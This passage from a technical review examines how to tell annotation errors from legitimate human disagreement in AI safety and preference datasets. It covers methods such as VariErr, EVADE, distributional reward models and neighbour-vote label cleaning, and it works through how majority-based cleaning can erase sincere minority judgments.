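- If they leave "harmful" undefined, as Anthropic largely did, the annotator can argue that moralising at users is itself a harm.

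The annotator might also have skimmed the refusal and imagined a lecture in it, which would be an error under any instructions. If both responses refuse in similar words, the annotator might choose the other one next time.

The majority can also be the ones in error, as when only one annotator recognises a slur.

It isn't clear how much of the variation in real datasets comes from annotators changing their own answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed the field and found that researchers rarely ask the same person twice. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels per item, but they chose only one in 83% of their responses. It concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. But someone who firmly chooses one label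 today can choose a different one next month. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators who rated 250 texts a second time agreed more with each other than either did with their own earlier ratings.

### Letting annotators judge their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, built a dataset, known as VariErr, in which annotators identify their own errors. The task is natural language inference. Given a first sentence, the annotator decides whether a second one must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed:

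1. In the first round, each annotator gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for an item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

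By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained.

The number of errors depends on who judges the labels. If a label had instead needed an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 236 labels would have failed. At least 107 of these labels therefore had an author who stood by them but no explanation that enough other annotators accepted.

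The opposite also happened when an annotator later rejected their own explanation but two of the others accepted it. The item pairs a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator chose "contradiction" because the statement gives the price in cents, not dollars. They may have noticed a mistake, or been persuaded by the explanations others gave for "neutral", but the rule counts the label as an error either way.

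Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. If an error is any departure from the consensus, ambiguous items have about nine times the odds of an error. If an error is a label that its author later rejects, ambiguous items have about a third lower odds. (The first figure is partly circular, because they identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.)

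They also found that self-rejection depended far more on the annotator than on the item. Some annotators may have been more careless, or more willing to admit a mistake. Chew and colleagues also caution that stable differences between annotators don't prove that several answers are valid, because one group may know more or rely on a misleading shortcut.

### How well detectors separate errors from variation

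Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the 878 labels by how suspicious they looked according to different methods. The table gives each method's average precision and the number of errors among its 100 most suspicious labels:

| What makes a label suspicious | Average precision (%) | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 finds its explanations weak | 17.6 | 21 |
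| Its loss curve resembles those of known errors | 17.7 | 18 |
| A model gave it a low probability during training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 finds its explanations weak | 31.3 | 46 |
| Few of 100 crowdworkers chose it | 32.5 | 35 |
| Few of the four annotators chose it | 40.8 | 42 |
| The other annotators rejected its explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

The methods that used only the texts and labels did little better than chance. One of them classified each label by its 20 nearest neighbours among the loss curves and reached only 17.7%, even though it used known errors from half of the dataset. Nobody tested a vote among neighbouring text embeddings.

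GPT-4 did much better, but it had the annotators' explanations, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Counting how many of the four annotators chose each label worked better still. Using a trained model's probabilities to break ties in that count raised average precision to 50.4%, the best result. A detector is therefore most useful when added to several human judgments, which many safety datasets lack.

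Many of the false alarms were legitimate variation. Of GPT-4's top 100 labels, 46 were errors and at most 11 were correct labels on items with a single valid answer. The remaining 43 or more were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. Some of these were to be expected, because about half or more of all the correct labels came from such items. But deleting GPT-4's top 100 would have removed almost as many legitimate alternatives as errors.

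### Replacing the annotators' explanations

Two rounds of expert annotation are expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) uses language models to write the explanations. Each model generates every reason it can for each possible label, then scores each reason from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if all its reasons score below a threshold.

Three of the four models produced reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators had given an average of 1.76 labels per item. Telling errors from legitimate disagreement therefore depends mostly on the scoring step.

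The best version used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given the reasons from all four models together. Its average precision was 26.8%, better than the 22.8% from training probabilities but below the 31.3% from GPT-4 with human explanations. The other 11 versions scored between 13.6% and 22.6%. All the language models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But a stronger model would still have only the text and the label, which don't show whether a particular annotator misclicked.

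Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models on the human data, after removing the flagged labels, to predict how 100 crowdworkers had divided on other items. Removing the labels that EVADE flagged raised F1 in all 24 combinations of detector and trained model. BERT's F1 rose from 0.58 to as much as 0.64. Removing the labels that the human annotators had retracted lowered it to 0.55.

This doesn't show that the language models find errors better than the annotators do. The 100 crowdworkers probably made some of the same mistakes, so a model trained without those mistakes would predict their answers less well. In 23 of the 24 combinations, removing the labels EVADE flagged also made the predicted split between labels less like the real one. F1 didn't reflect this because it depends mostly on the most popular label. That split matters more than F1 for preserving legitimate disagreement.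 Zuo and colleagues warn that the method could marginalise minority views, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for review.

### Why people prefer different responses

There is no dataset like VariErr for preference pairs, but Zhang and colleagues examined why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as having diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

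They read a sample of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
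| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the assistant is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one HelpSteer2 example, the prompt tells the assistant to pretend to be a database server, and the two responses interpret this in different but reasonable ways. One describes itself as a server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input.

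Safety disagreements are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response says there are none while the other lists some. Disagreements between two refusals are four times as common as those between a refusal and a response that complies. In one of these, the user asks why Latinos are privileged, and both responses reject the premise, one gently and the other opening with an apology and a correction. The dispute here is over whether a refusal is prudent or preachy, and a label for which refusal is "less harmful" has little to do with harm.

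The last row of the table concerns mistakes in the responses, not in the labels. A label may be an error if the annotator missed a false statement in a response, but it may be a legitimate disagreement if the annotator noticed the statement and thought it unimportant.

The study is strong evidence that reasonable people could disagree about most of these pairs, but weaker evidence that the annotators did so deliberately, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts. If a careless annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, they would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

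A language model is a biased judge of these disputes. Zhang and colleagues had one judge the MultiPref pairs that came from Anthropic's prompts and had divided human annotators. When one response complied and the other refused, the model chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, it chose the refusal that criticised the user's request or values 65% of the time and the one that didn't 25%. Letting the model decide would usually overrule the annotator who found the refusal preachy.

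### Predicting where people will disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which can't show whether people agree about it. A probability of 0.62 that response A is better than response B could mean that everyone finds the two nearly equal, or that 62% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a distributional reward model, which predicts an average score and a spread for each response. The difference between two responses' scores therefore has a range of likely values. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads so that the predicted share of each answer matches the annotators' actual answers as closely as possible.

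Suppose A's average score is half a point higher than B's, and the scores follow independent bell curves. The predicted shares depend on the spread:

| Spread of each score (standard deviation) | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 26% | 26% | 16% | 8% |

Nobody prefers B in the first row, but almost a quarter of people do in the second. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model with the same half-point difference gives A a 0.62 probability of being preferred. The distributional model marks a pair as divided when the spreads are large compared with the difference between the averages.

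Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models identify pairs of responses that people disagree on. They used the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a pair people disagree on as more divisive than a pair they agree on. On MultiPref, the AUROC was 0.46 for a standard reward model and 0.62 for a distributional one. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, and to 0.65 for a version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. The distributional model was as good as the standard one at predicting which response people preferred.

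The gain is smaller than it looks, because the standard models did slightly worse than chance. Reversing the standard model's ranking on MultiPref would give an AUROC of 0.54. The new model's AUROC is 0.62, so it still ranks a pair that annotators disagreed on below one they agreed on almost four times in ten.

The model also predicts disagreement without distinguishing its causes. If annotators are careless with long responses, the predicted spread for long responses will be large, just as it would be if people had different tastes. A developer could use the predictions to decide which pairs need more annotators, but not to identify which existing labels are errors.

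### Preferences that form a cycle

Even if every label is a careful judgment, pooling labels from different people can produce a pattern that no individual holds. Suppose a user asks a risky question and the assistant could refuse, give a partial answer or give a full answer. Three people rank the options like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
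| Ben | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| Carla | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer |

Each ranking makes sense. Ana wants as little risk as possible. Ben wants some help but not too much detail. Carla wants a full answer and thinks an honest refusal is better than half an answer.

Two of the three annotators prefer the refusal to the partial answer, two prefer the partial answer to the full one, and two prefer the full answer to the refusal. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though no individual's preferences do.

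No reward model can match these votes. For a two-thirds majority, the Bradley-Terry formula requires the winner's score to be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The refusal would have to score 0.69 more than the partial answer, the partial answer 0.69 more than the full answer, and the full answer 0.69 more than the refusal. Together, these gaps would put the refusal's score 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three options the same score, so the model learns no preference from three people with clear opinions.

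Removing the minority judgments makes this worse. Each person is outvoted once, so three of the nine comparisons are removed. The remaining six are unanimous on every pair but still form a circle. The best scores are still equal, and they fit the data much less well than before, even though the dataset looks cleaner.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the embedding determines how much this problem affects a reward model. The paper splits the model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from responses that the embedding can't distinguish, so the model has to give them the same score. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores could match.

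In the example, an embedding that can't distinguish partial from full answers hides the circle. People then seem evenly divided between preferring a refusal and preferring an answer, and equal scores fit that split perfectly. But the model has lost the information that two thirds of people prefer a partial answer to a full one. A finer embedding recovers that information, but it also exposes the circle, so the model still can't use it.

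Dong and colleagues proved that as an embedding gets finer, the first part of the loss can't increase and a lower bound on the second part can't decrease. They found the same trade-off in joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot dialogues, using public sentence-embedding models. The total loss was often lowest for a medium-sized embedding.

The joke and sushi data are the clearest evidence that pooling different people's preferences causes the cycles, because the researchers derived those comparisons from each person's own ratings or rankings, which can't contain a cycle. In the chatbot comparisons, careless or unstable answers could also produce cycles. It is unclear how common cycles are in safety data. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt can't reveal them directly, since a cycle needs at least three options.

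### The case against keeping every label

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that datasets should preserve human label variation as a record of people's differing values, even when it doesn't improve a model. They exclude misclicks and misread instructions from this variation, but acknowledge that these errors are still hard to identify in practice.

The main objection to keeping every answer is that some are errors rather than legitimate disagreements. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that even highly subjective tasks contain careless answers, and that treating every answer as equally valid preserves them. They suggest using the type of task to tell errors from disagreements. If people disagree about how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, someone has miscounted, but a disagreement about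 whether a remark is sexist may reflect people's experiences and beliefs.

They recommend a small trial before the main annotation. If clearer instructions make a disagreement disappear, unclear instructions probably caused it. Zhang and colleagues traced about 20% of disagreements to ambiguous prompts, and most of these might also disappear if annotators knew which reading to assume.

But instructions can also suppress real differences. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement among its annotators. The rules defined violence in a way that few viewers would share, putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

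*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model meant to remove careless answers while keeping differences between groups. The model assumes that each group of annotators, such as an age group, has one true label for each item, and that an annotator either gives that label or answers according to a personal pattern unrelated to the item. It estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's reliability together. If several members of a group give the same unusual answer, it is probably the group's view, whereas an annotator who often differs from the rest of the group is probably unreliable.

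In simulations with a majority and a minority group, the estimated reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true reliability. The correlation was only 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one true label for everyone, partly because that model counts minority views as poor work.

However, identifying a small group's view takes many more labels. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's view 92% of the time when it made up 30% of annotators, but even fifteen were not enough when it made up 10%. By that standard, MultiPref's four annotators per pair would be too few to establish a small group's view.

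On real data, a model predicted how different groups would rate a text's politeness better with the filtered labels than with either the majority vote or the full set of raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to a safety label, there was no significant difference between the methods. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness examples, they found that people disagreed about questions such as whether swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive, and that these disagreements didn't correspond to the groups.

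This is also the method's main weakness as a way to protect dissent. It treats any departure from the group's label as "spam", even when the annotator was careful. It can preserve a minority judgment shared by a whole group, but not a person's disagreement with their own group.

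## How a neighbour vote treats minority judgments

A neighbour vote checks one person's judgment of a text against other people's judgments of other texts. The case for removing or reversing the labels it flags rests on three premises:

1. A text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label.
2. Each text has exactly one true label.
3. A recorded label differs from the true one only because of a random mistake.

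If all three premises hold, a label that most neighbours contradict is probably a mistake. SimiFeat relies on all three. Zhu, Dong and Liu assume each item has a single clean label, call any other recorded label "corrupted", and treat the labels of an item and its neighbours as independent observations of one underlying label. This works well for photographs of cats and trucks, but people can reasonably dispute each premise for safety labels and preferences.

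### Premise 1: nearby texts share a true label

This premise often fails for general-purpose embeddings, which tend to group texts by topic. A defender of the method can reply that the vote works as long as most neighbours share the text's true label, and that developers can adapt the embedding to the task.

Zhu, Dong and Liu tried this on a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web. A classifier trained on all of them reached 70.3% accuracy. Filtering the labels with a network trained on other photographs raised accuracy to 72.4%, and first training that network for one pass through the clothing data raised it to 73.6%.

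A good average can hide a bad result for one kind of text. If 95% of texts have neighbours with the same true label, the other 5% could include almost everything written in a particular dialect. A developer would need to check whether neighbours share a true label separately for each kind of text that matters.

### Premise 2: each text has one true label

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why a text may have no single true label. The question may be too vague, or people who understand it perfectly may still disagree. They also cite a study in which annotators were less likely to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than that it had the features the rule describes. Similarly, a safety annotator might agree that a reply explains how to open a lock but deny that it is harmful.

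One reply is that this depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity, and a detailed safety policy moves a task towards the objective end. Fleisig and colleagues note that people disagree even on seemingly clear tasks, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, though that example mostly shows that the instructions need to specify whether pictures count.

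A bolder reply is to define the true label as the one most annotators would choose. A moderation system has to block a message or let it through, and following the majority is a defensible policy. (A developer can also choose to favour a minority, as the low thresholds for Civil Comments did, and a neighbour vote then works against that choice.)

This definition makes premise 2 true, but it changes what counts as a wrong label. An annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority now produces a "wrong" label without making a mistake, so premise 3 is false for that label.

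*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what the rater thinks. By this definition, a sincere minority judgment is not noisy. The neighbours' labels can't settle whether a label is noisy in this sense, because they mostly show what other people think.

### Premise 3: departures are random mistakes

Disagreements often follow a pattern. Chew and colleagues reanalysed VariErr, the dataset whose annotators judged one another's explanations, and found that certain pairs consistently agreed or clashed. They concluded that the disagreement was mostly systematic rather than random noise around a common answer. But VariErr has only four annotators, so the pattern may be peculiar to them.

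In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism after reviewing 346 papers on data annotation. They argue that statistical models treat people as noisy sensors of a single truth and therefore wrongly count differing views as error.

A defender of the neighbour vote can reply that a consistent view isn't necessarily a valid one. Some answers also express no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the context, to answers with no preference behind them. Treating the last kind as random noise is reasonable, and removing them doesn't exclude anyone's view.

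Premise 3 claims both that departures from the true label are independent of one another and that they are mistakes. The calculations behind the vote use only the independence claim. If texts go to annotators at random, sincere dissent can be as independent as careless errors. The vote can then work as designed and still remove labels that aren't mistakes.

### What happens to a 20% minority

Suppose an assistant has written 1,000 jokes about religion, and 80% of annotators sincerely consider such jokes harmless while 20% consider them harmful. Each joke goes to one randomly chosen annotator, and nobody makes a mistake. A joke's ten nearest neighbours are all other jokes about religion, so the vote counts eleven labels, including its own, and six are enough to win.

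The vote keeps a "harmful" label only if at least five of the ten neighbours are also labelled "harmful". The probabilities of zero to four such neighbours are 0.107, 0.268, 0.302, 0.201 and 0.088, which add up to 0.967, so the vote flags about 97% of the dissenting labels. It flags a "harmless" label only if at least six of the ten neighbours are labelled "harmful", which happens 0.6% of the time.

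On average, the vote flags 193 of the 200 "harmful" labels and 5 of the 800 "harmless" ones. Removing the flagged jokes leaves 7 "harmful" labels and 795 "harmless" ones, so the dissenting share falls from 20% to about 0.8%. Reversing the flagged labels instead would reduce it to about 1.2%.

Larger minorities keep more of their labels:

| Annotators who dissent | Dissenting labels flagged | Majority labels flagged | Dissenting share after removal |
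|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 97% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 85% | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 63% | 17% | 23% |

Even when 40% of annotators dissent, a vote among 10 neighbours cuts their share of the labels by almost half. Using 20 neighbours would reduce it further, to about 16%. Adding neighbours makes the vote better at removing random errors and, for the same reason, better at removing dissent.

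A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" might give the same answers before and after this cleaning, since most of the labels are "harmless" either way. But its probabilities would change. Trained on the original labels, it should give a joke of this kind a 20% chance of being labelled "harmful". After cleaning, that probability would fall below 1%, and a developer could no longer use it to find contested cases.

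The effect on a reward model could be larger. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one kind of response to another, and the vote treats their preference pairs as it treats the jokes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4. After cleaning, the labels show a 99.2% preference, and the difference rises to 4.8. Reinforcement learning would push the assistant much harder towards the majority's choice.

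### Why random errors look the same

Now suppose every annotator considers the jokes harmless but clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. Each joke again has a 20% chance of getting the label "harmful", independently of the others. Any particular arrangement of 200 "harmful" and 800 "harmless" labels has the same probability as before, 0.2^200 × 0.8^800.

A mixture can produce the same data too. If 10% of annotators dissent and everyone clicks the wrong button 12.5% of the time, the chance of a "harmful" label is 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125, which is also 0.2. The vote behaves identically in all three cases, but the value of its flags is completely different:

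| Source of the "harmful" labels | Flags per 1,000 labels | Flags that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks only | 198 | 97% |
| Some dissent and some wrong clicks | 198 | 55% |
| Dissent only | 198 | 0% |

A detector that scores well on randomly reversed labels could therefore have a precision of zero on a topic where people sincerely disagree.

No method can reliably tell label errors from dissent if it has only the texts and one label for each. Suppose a program outputs, with probability r, that the "harmful" labels are errors. The data are the same whether the labels are errors or dissent, so r is the same too. The program is wrong with probability 1 − r if the labels are errors and with probability r if they are dissent. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, even if more jokes are added to the dataset.

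A language model might have learned that jokes about religion divide people and recipes usually don't. A developer can use this outside knowledge to predict where dissent is likely, but not to determine whether the person who labelled a particular joke objected to it or clicked the wrong button.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general result for preference pairs. They allow any number of anonymous annotators per pair, each of whom has to choose one response. If 80% choose response A, at least three explanations fit equally well:

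- Everyone leans towards A but chooses B 20% of the time.
- 80% of people always choose A, and 20% always choose B.
- 60% of people firmly prefer A, and the other 40% have no preference and choose at random.

Averaging the answers makes sense when annotators differ through random variation. When their disagreement is lasting, a developer should keep both views, and when they are forced to choose without having a preference, a developer should let them say so. In the paper's simulations, a rule that used 512 anonymous labels per pair was hardly better than chance at choosing between averaging, keeping both views and asking further. Repeated answers from the same annotators can distinguish lasting disagreement from random variation, and a "no preference" option reveals the forced choices.

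*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) proves that C classes require at least 2C − 1 labels per item, extending the earlier result that two classes require three. Its method takes the extra labels from nearest neighbours, as the estimator of the noise transition matrix does.

This solution assumes that everyone who labels an item is trying to report the same true class, so it doesn't help with the jokes. If three different people label a joke, the chance that all three say "harmless" is 0.8³, or 51%, whether the other 20% of answers are wrong clicks or sincere objections.

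### A minority of annotators and a minority of texts

The people who object to the jokes are a minority of annotators, and their labels are spread among ordinary texts. Texts can also be in a minority when they use a dialect or cover a subject that is rare in the dataset. The vote's effect on these texts' labels depends on where the texts lie in the embedding and who labels them.

Suppose 20% of annotators speak a dialect in which a certain word is friendly, while everyone else takes it for an insult. The texts that use the word are close together, so their neighbours are mostly other texts in the dialect. The vote's effect then depends on who labels these texts:

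| Who labels the dialect texts | Nearby labels from speakers | Speakers' labels flagged | Other people's labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators chosen at random | 20% | 97% | 0.6% |
| Mostly speakers of the dialect | 70% | 5% | 85% |

Even in a separate region of the embedding space, a neighbour vote protects the speakers' judgments only if the speakers supply most of the labels there. If they do, the vote keeps their labels, even though they are a small part of the whole workforce, and flags the labels of people who misunderstood the word.

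One prolific annotator's labels can also form a local majority. Fleisig and colleagues note that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how many items one person may label. If one person labels most of the texts on a subject, the vote will tend to keep that person's labels and flag those that disagree, even if that person's opinion is unusual.

Rare texts scattered among common ones have the opposite problem. For example, a coded threat might read like ordinary gardening advice. Every annotator might understand the code and agree that the text is harmful. But if its ten neighbours are harmless gardening texts, each with a 10% chance of being mislabelled, the vote flags the correct "harmful" label 99.8% of the time. The annotators' agreement makes no difference because the vote counts only the labels on other texts.

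When k = 10, the surrounding texts outvote a group of five similar texts, and one labelling error is enough for them to outvote a group of six. If an annotator mistakenly labels one of six coded threats "harmless", each of the other five has five "harmful" votes, counting its own label, against six "harmless" votes. The vote therefore flags all five correct labels and fails to flag the wrong one.

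### Whose judgments majority voting removes

Most of the evidence about lost minority judgments comes from studies of aggregation, which combines several people's labels for the same text. These studies can show whose judgments are at risk, but they don't measure the effect of a neighbour vote.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a dataset of positive and negative texts with 1,481 annotators, average agreement was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

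The racial gap is small compared with the differences between individuals, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each of the two groups. About a third of all annotators agreed very little with the majority. Some may have been careless, but the agreement scores don't show which.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that annotators from the group a remark targets often have the most relevant experience but may be a small part of the annotator pool, so a majority vote can hide their view.

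They trained a model to predict how offensive each annotator would find a text, from 0 to 4. With only the text, the predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the annotator's demographic details and answers to a survey about online content reduced the average error to 0.69. Purely random mistakes would not be predictable from this information, so the improvement is evidence against premise 3. It doesn't prove that the judgments are well founded, since some people may give higher ratings to everything.

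For sexism, majority voting seems to favour the types that are easy to recognise. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied a dataset in which three annotators assigned each post to one of 11 types of sexism or to none. One post was a joke that women drivers are good at stunt work because one of them crashed into a garage door. Its majority label was "descriptive attack" and its minority label was "backhanded compliment".

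They compared how often three ways of choosing the final label selected five types that they considered harder to identify:

| How they chose the final label | Posts with one of the five types |
|---|---|
| The label most annotators chose | 10.9% |
| An expert's label | 12.0% |
| The label fewest annotators chose | 26.1% |

Part of this difference is automatic, because choosing the least popular label for each post favours rare types even when the label is a mistake. Pandya and colleagues therefore had an expert examine 100 disagreements from this dataset and 100 from another. The expert judged 76% of the first set and 69% of the second to be valid, and the rest to be noise.

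A disagreement counted as valid if it had a reasonable justification, so the annotator may still have chosen the label by accident. In the first dataset, most valid disagreements arose because several types fitted the same post and annotators had to choose one. A majority vote loses information about the post in these cases, even though the disagreement is not a conflict of values.

Training on majority labels can make the loss larger. Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice accounted for 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data, but only 0.15% of the predictions from each of two models trained this way. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the models had too few examples of some types to learn them.

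### What is known about neighbour methods

LEMON is a neighbour method for finding images with the wrong caption. In the paper's impact statement, Zhang and colleagues warn that it may flag correct but unusual examples, such as rare concepts, dialect phrases and images from minority groups. Removing these could bias a model trained on the remaining data. They recommend having experts review the flagged examples instead of deleting them automatically.

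LEMON flags many correct examples. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand the 200 most suspicious images in each of four datasets without added errors. Depending on the dataset, between 10% and 41% of these images had the wrong label or caption, so most of the flags they checked were false alarms. The percentages don't show whether the false alarms fell mainly on unusual images or on particular groups.

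Expert review also has a weakness. Munir and colleagues report that people who check a machine's suggestions are more likely to confirm a plausible one than to make the effort to disagree. Reviewers of flagged labels should therefore give their own judgment before they see the result of the neighbour vote.

A literature search found no study that compares how often a neighbour method flags labels from different groups of annotators. The difference could be large. Suppose one group makes up 20% of annotators, and 60% of its members find the religious jokes harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else. The overall dissenting share is still 20%. The vote would flag 58% of the group's labels and 10% of everyone else's, and removing the flagged labels would cut the group's share of the dataset from 20% to about 10%.

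Researchers could measure this with existing data. The dataset that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used has ratings from five annotators per text and records each annotator's race, gender and political views. A researcher could convert the ratings to "offensive" or "not offensive", keep one randomly chosen label per text, run the neighbour vote and compare how often it flags each group's labels.

The comparison would also need some texts on which nobody could reasonably disagree, to check whether one group makes more mistakes. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe such control items as a way to check quality without penalising disagreement. If two groups did equally well on the control items and labelled similar texts, but the vote flagged one group's labels twice as often, the extra flags would probably reflect that group's judgments rather than carelessness.

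## Comparing an annotator's ratings of similar items

If a dataset records who gave each label, a method can compare each label with the same annotator's labels on similar items instead of with other annotators' labels. The method then won't flag someone who always rates jokes about religion as harmful just because others disagree.

Suppose an annotator has labelled five such jokes and clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. If the method flags a label when at least three of the other four differ from it, it catches 95% of the wrong clicks and flags 0.4% of the labels the annotator intended. These rates are the same for people who find the jokes harmful and people who don't, whereas the neighbour vote in the previous section flagged 97% of the dissenting labels.

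The check only works if one person has labelled several similar items, which rarely happens by chance. If each text in a dataset of 10,000 has 50 close neighbours, an annotator who labels 200 random texts will label, on average, only one of any given text's neighbours. A developer could assign similar texts to the same person, but most of the labels in that neighbourhood would then come from that person, and an ordinary neighbour vote could no longer detect their mistakes.

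A person's answers to some items help predict their answers to similar ones. Li and colleagues, who built PluriHarms, had GPT-4.1 predict an annotator's harm ratings from a few of that person's other ratings. With 10 or 20 examples, the predictions were better when the examples were the prompts with the closest embeddings than when they were chosen at random. With 50 examples, the advantage disappeared.

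### Changing scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms. They embedded the prompts with a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and paired prompts that the same person had rated. The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart:

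| Dataset | What people rated | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Quality of a reply, 1 to 100 | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | Harm of a prompt, 0 to 100 | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

In the most striking case, a PRISM user wrote "Hello" and the assistant replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

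The embedding hardly mattered in PRISM, because 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts. The two replies were the same in only 65 pairs, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the person may have liked one reply better, so the 19.9% is not the rate at which people contradicted themselves.

A robustness check in the same paper gives PRISM a rate of 54.9% at the same 0.9 threshold, based on 43,933 pairs. Each pair probably consists of different replies to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues showed participants up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, and an average of 3.75 replies to each of 8,011 prompts gives about 42,000 pairs, close to the number in the check. People are supposed to score competing replies differently. The median annotator's rate of 56.4% probably comes from these pairs too, since it is close to 54.9%.

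Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model by hand:

| Explanation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | The "Hello" exchange |
| A preference formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 9% | A reply that only repeats the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
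| A real but unsettled view | 2% | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

All 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in the first group, partly because the researchers chose that group when they couldn't think of a reason to care about the reply.

The rating screen may explain some of the changes. Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's number so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones, but this also made scores hard to repeat. In the opening turn, the annotator saw the reply alongside others, so a 10 could have meant "the worst of these four".

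A change in scores also doesn't always change the preference. If an annotator rates two replies 60 and 40 one day and 90 and 70 another day, both scores rise by 30 points, but the preference label stays the same.

### Similar prompts that differ in harm

Only seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms passed the similarity threshold, so all 673 comparisons come from these pairs, each rated by up to 100 people. Most of the comparisons (392) come from the four pairs, mentioned in the first section, in which Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other.

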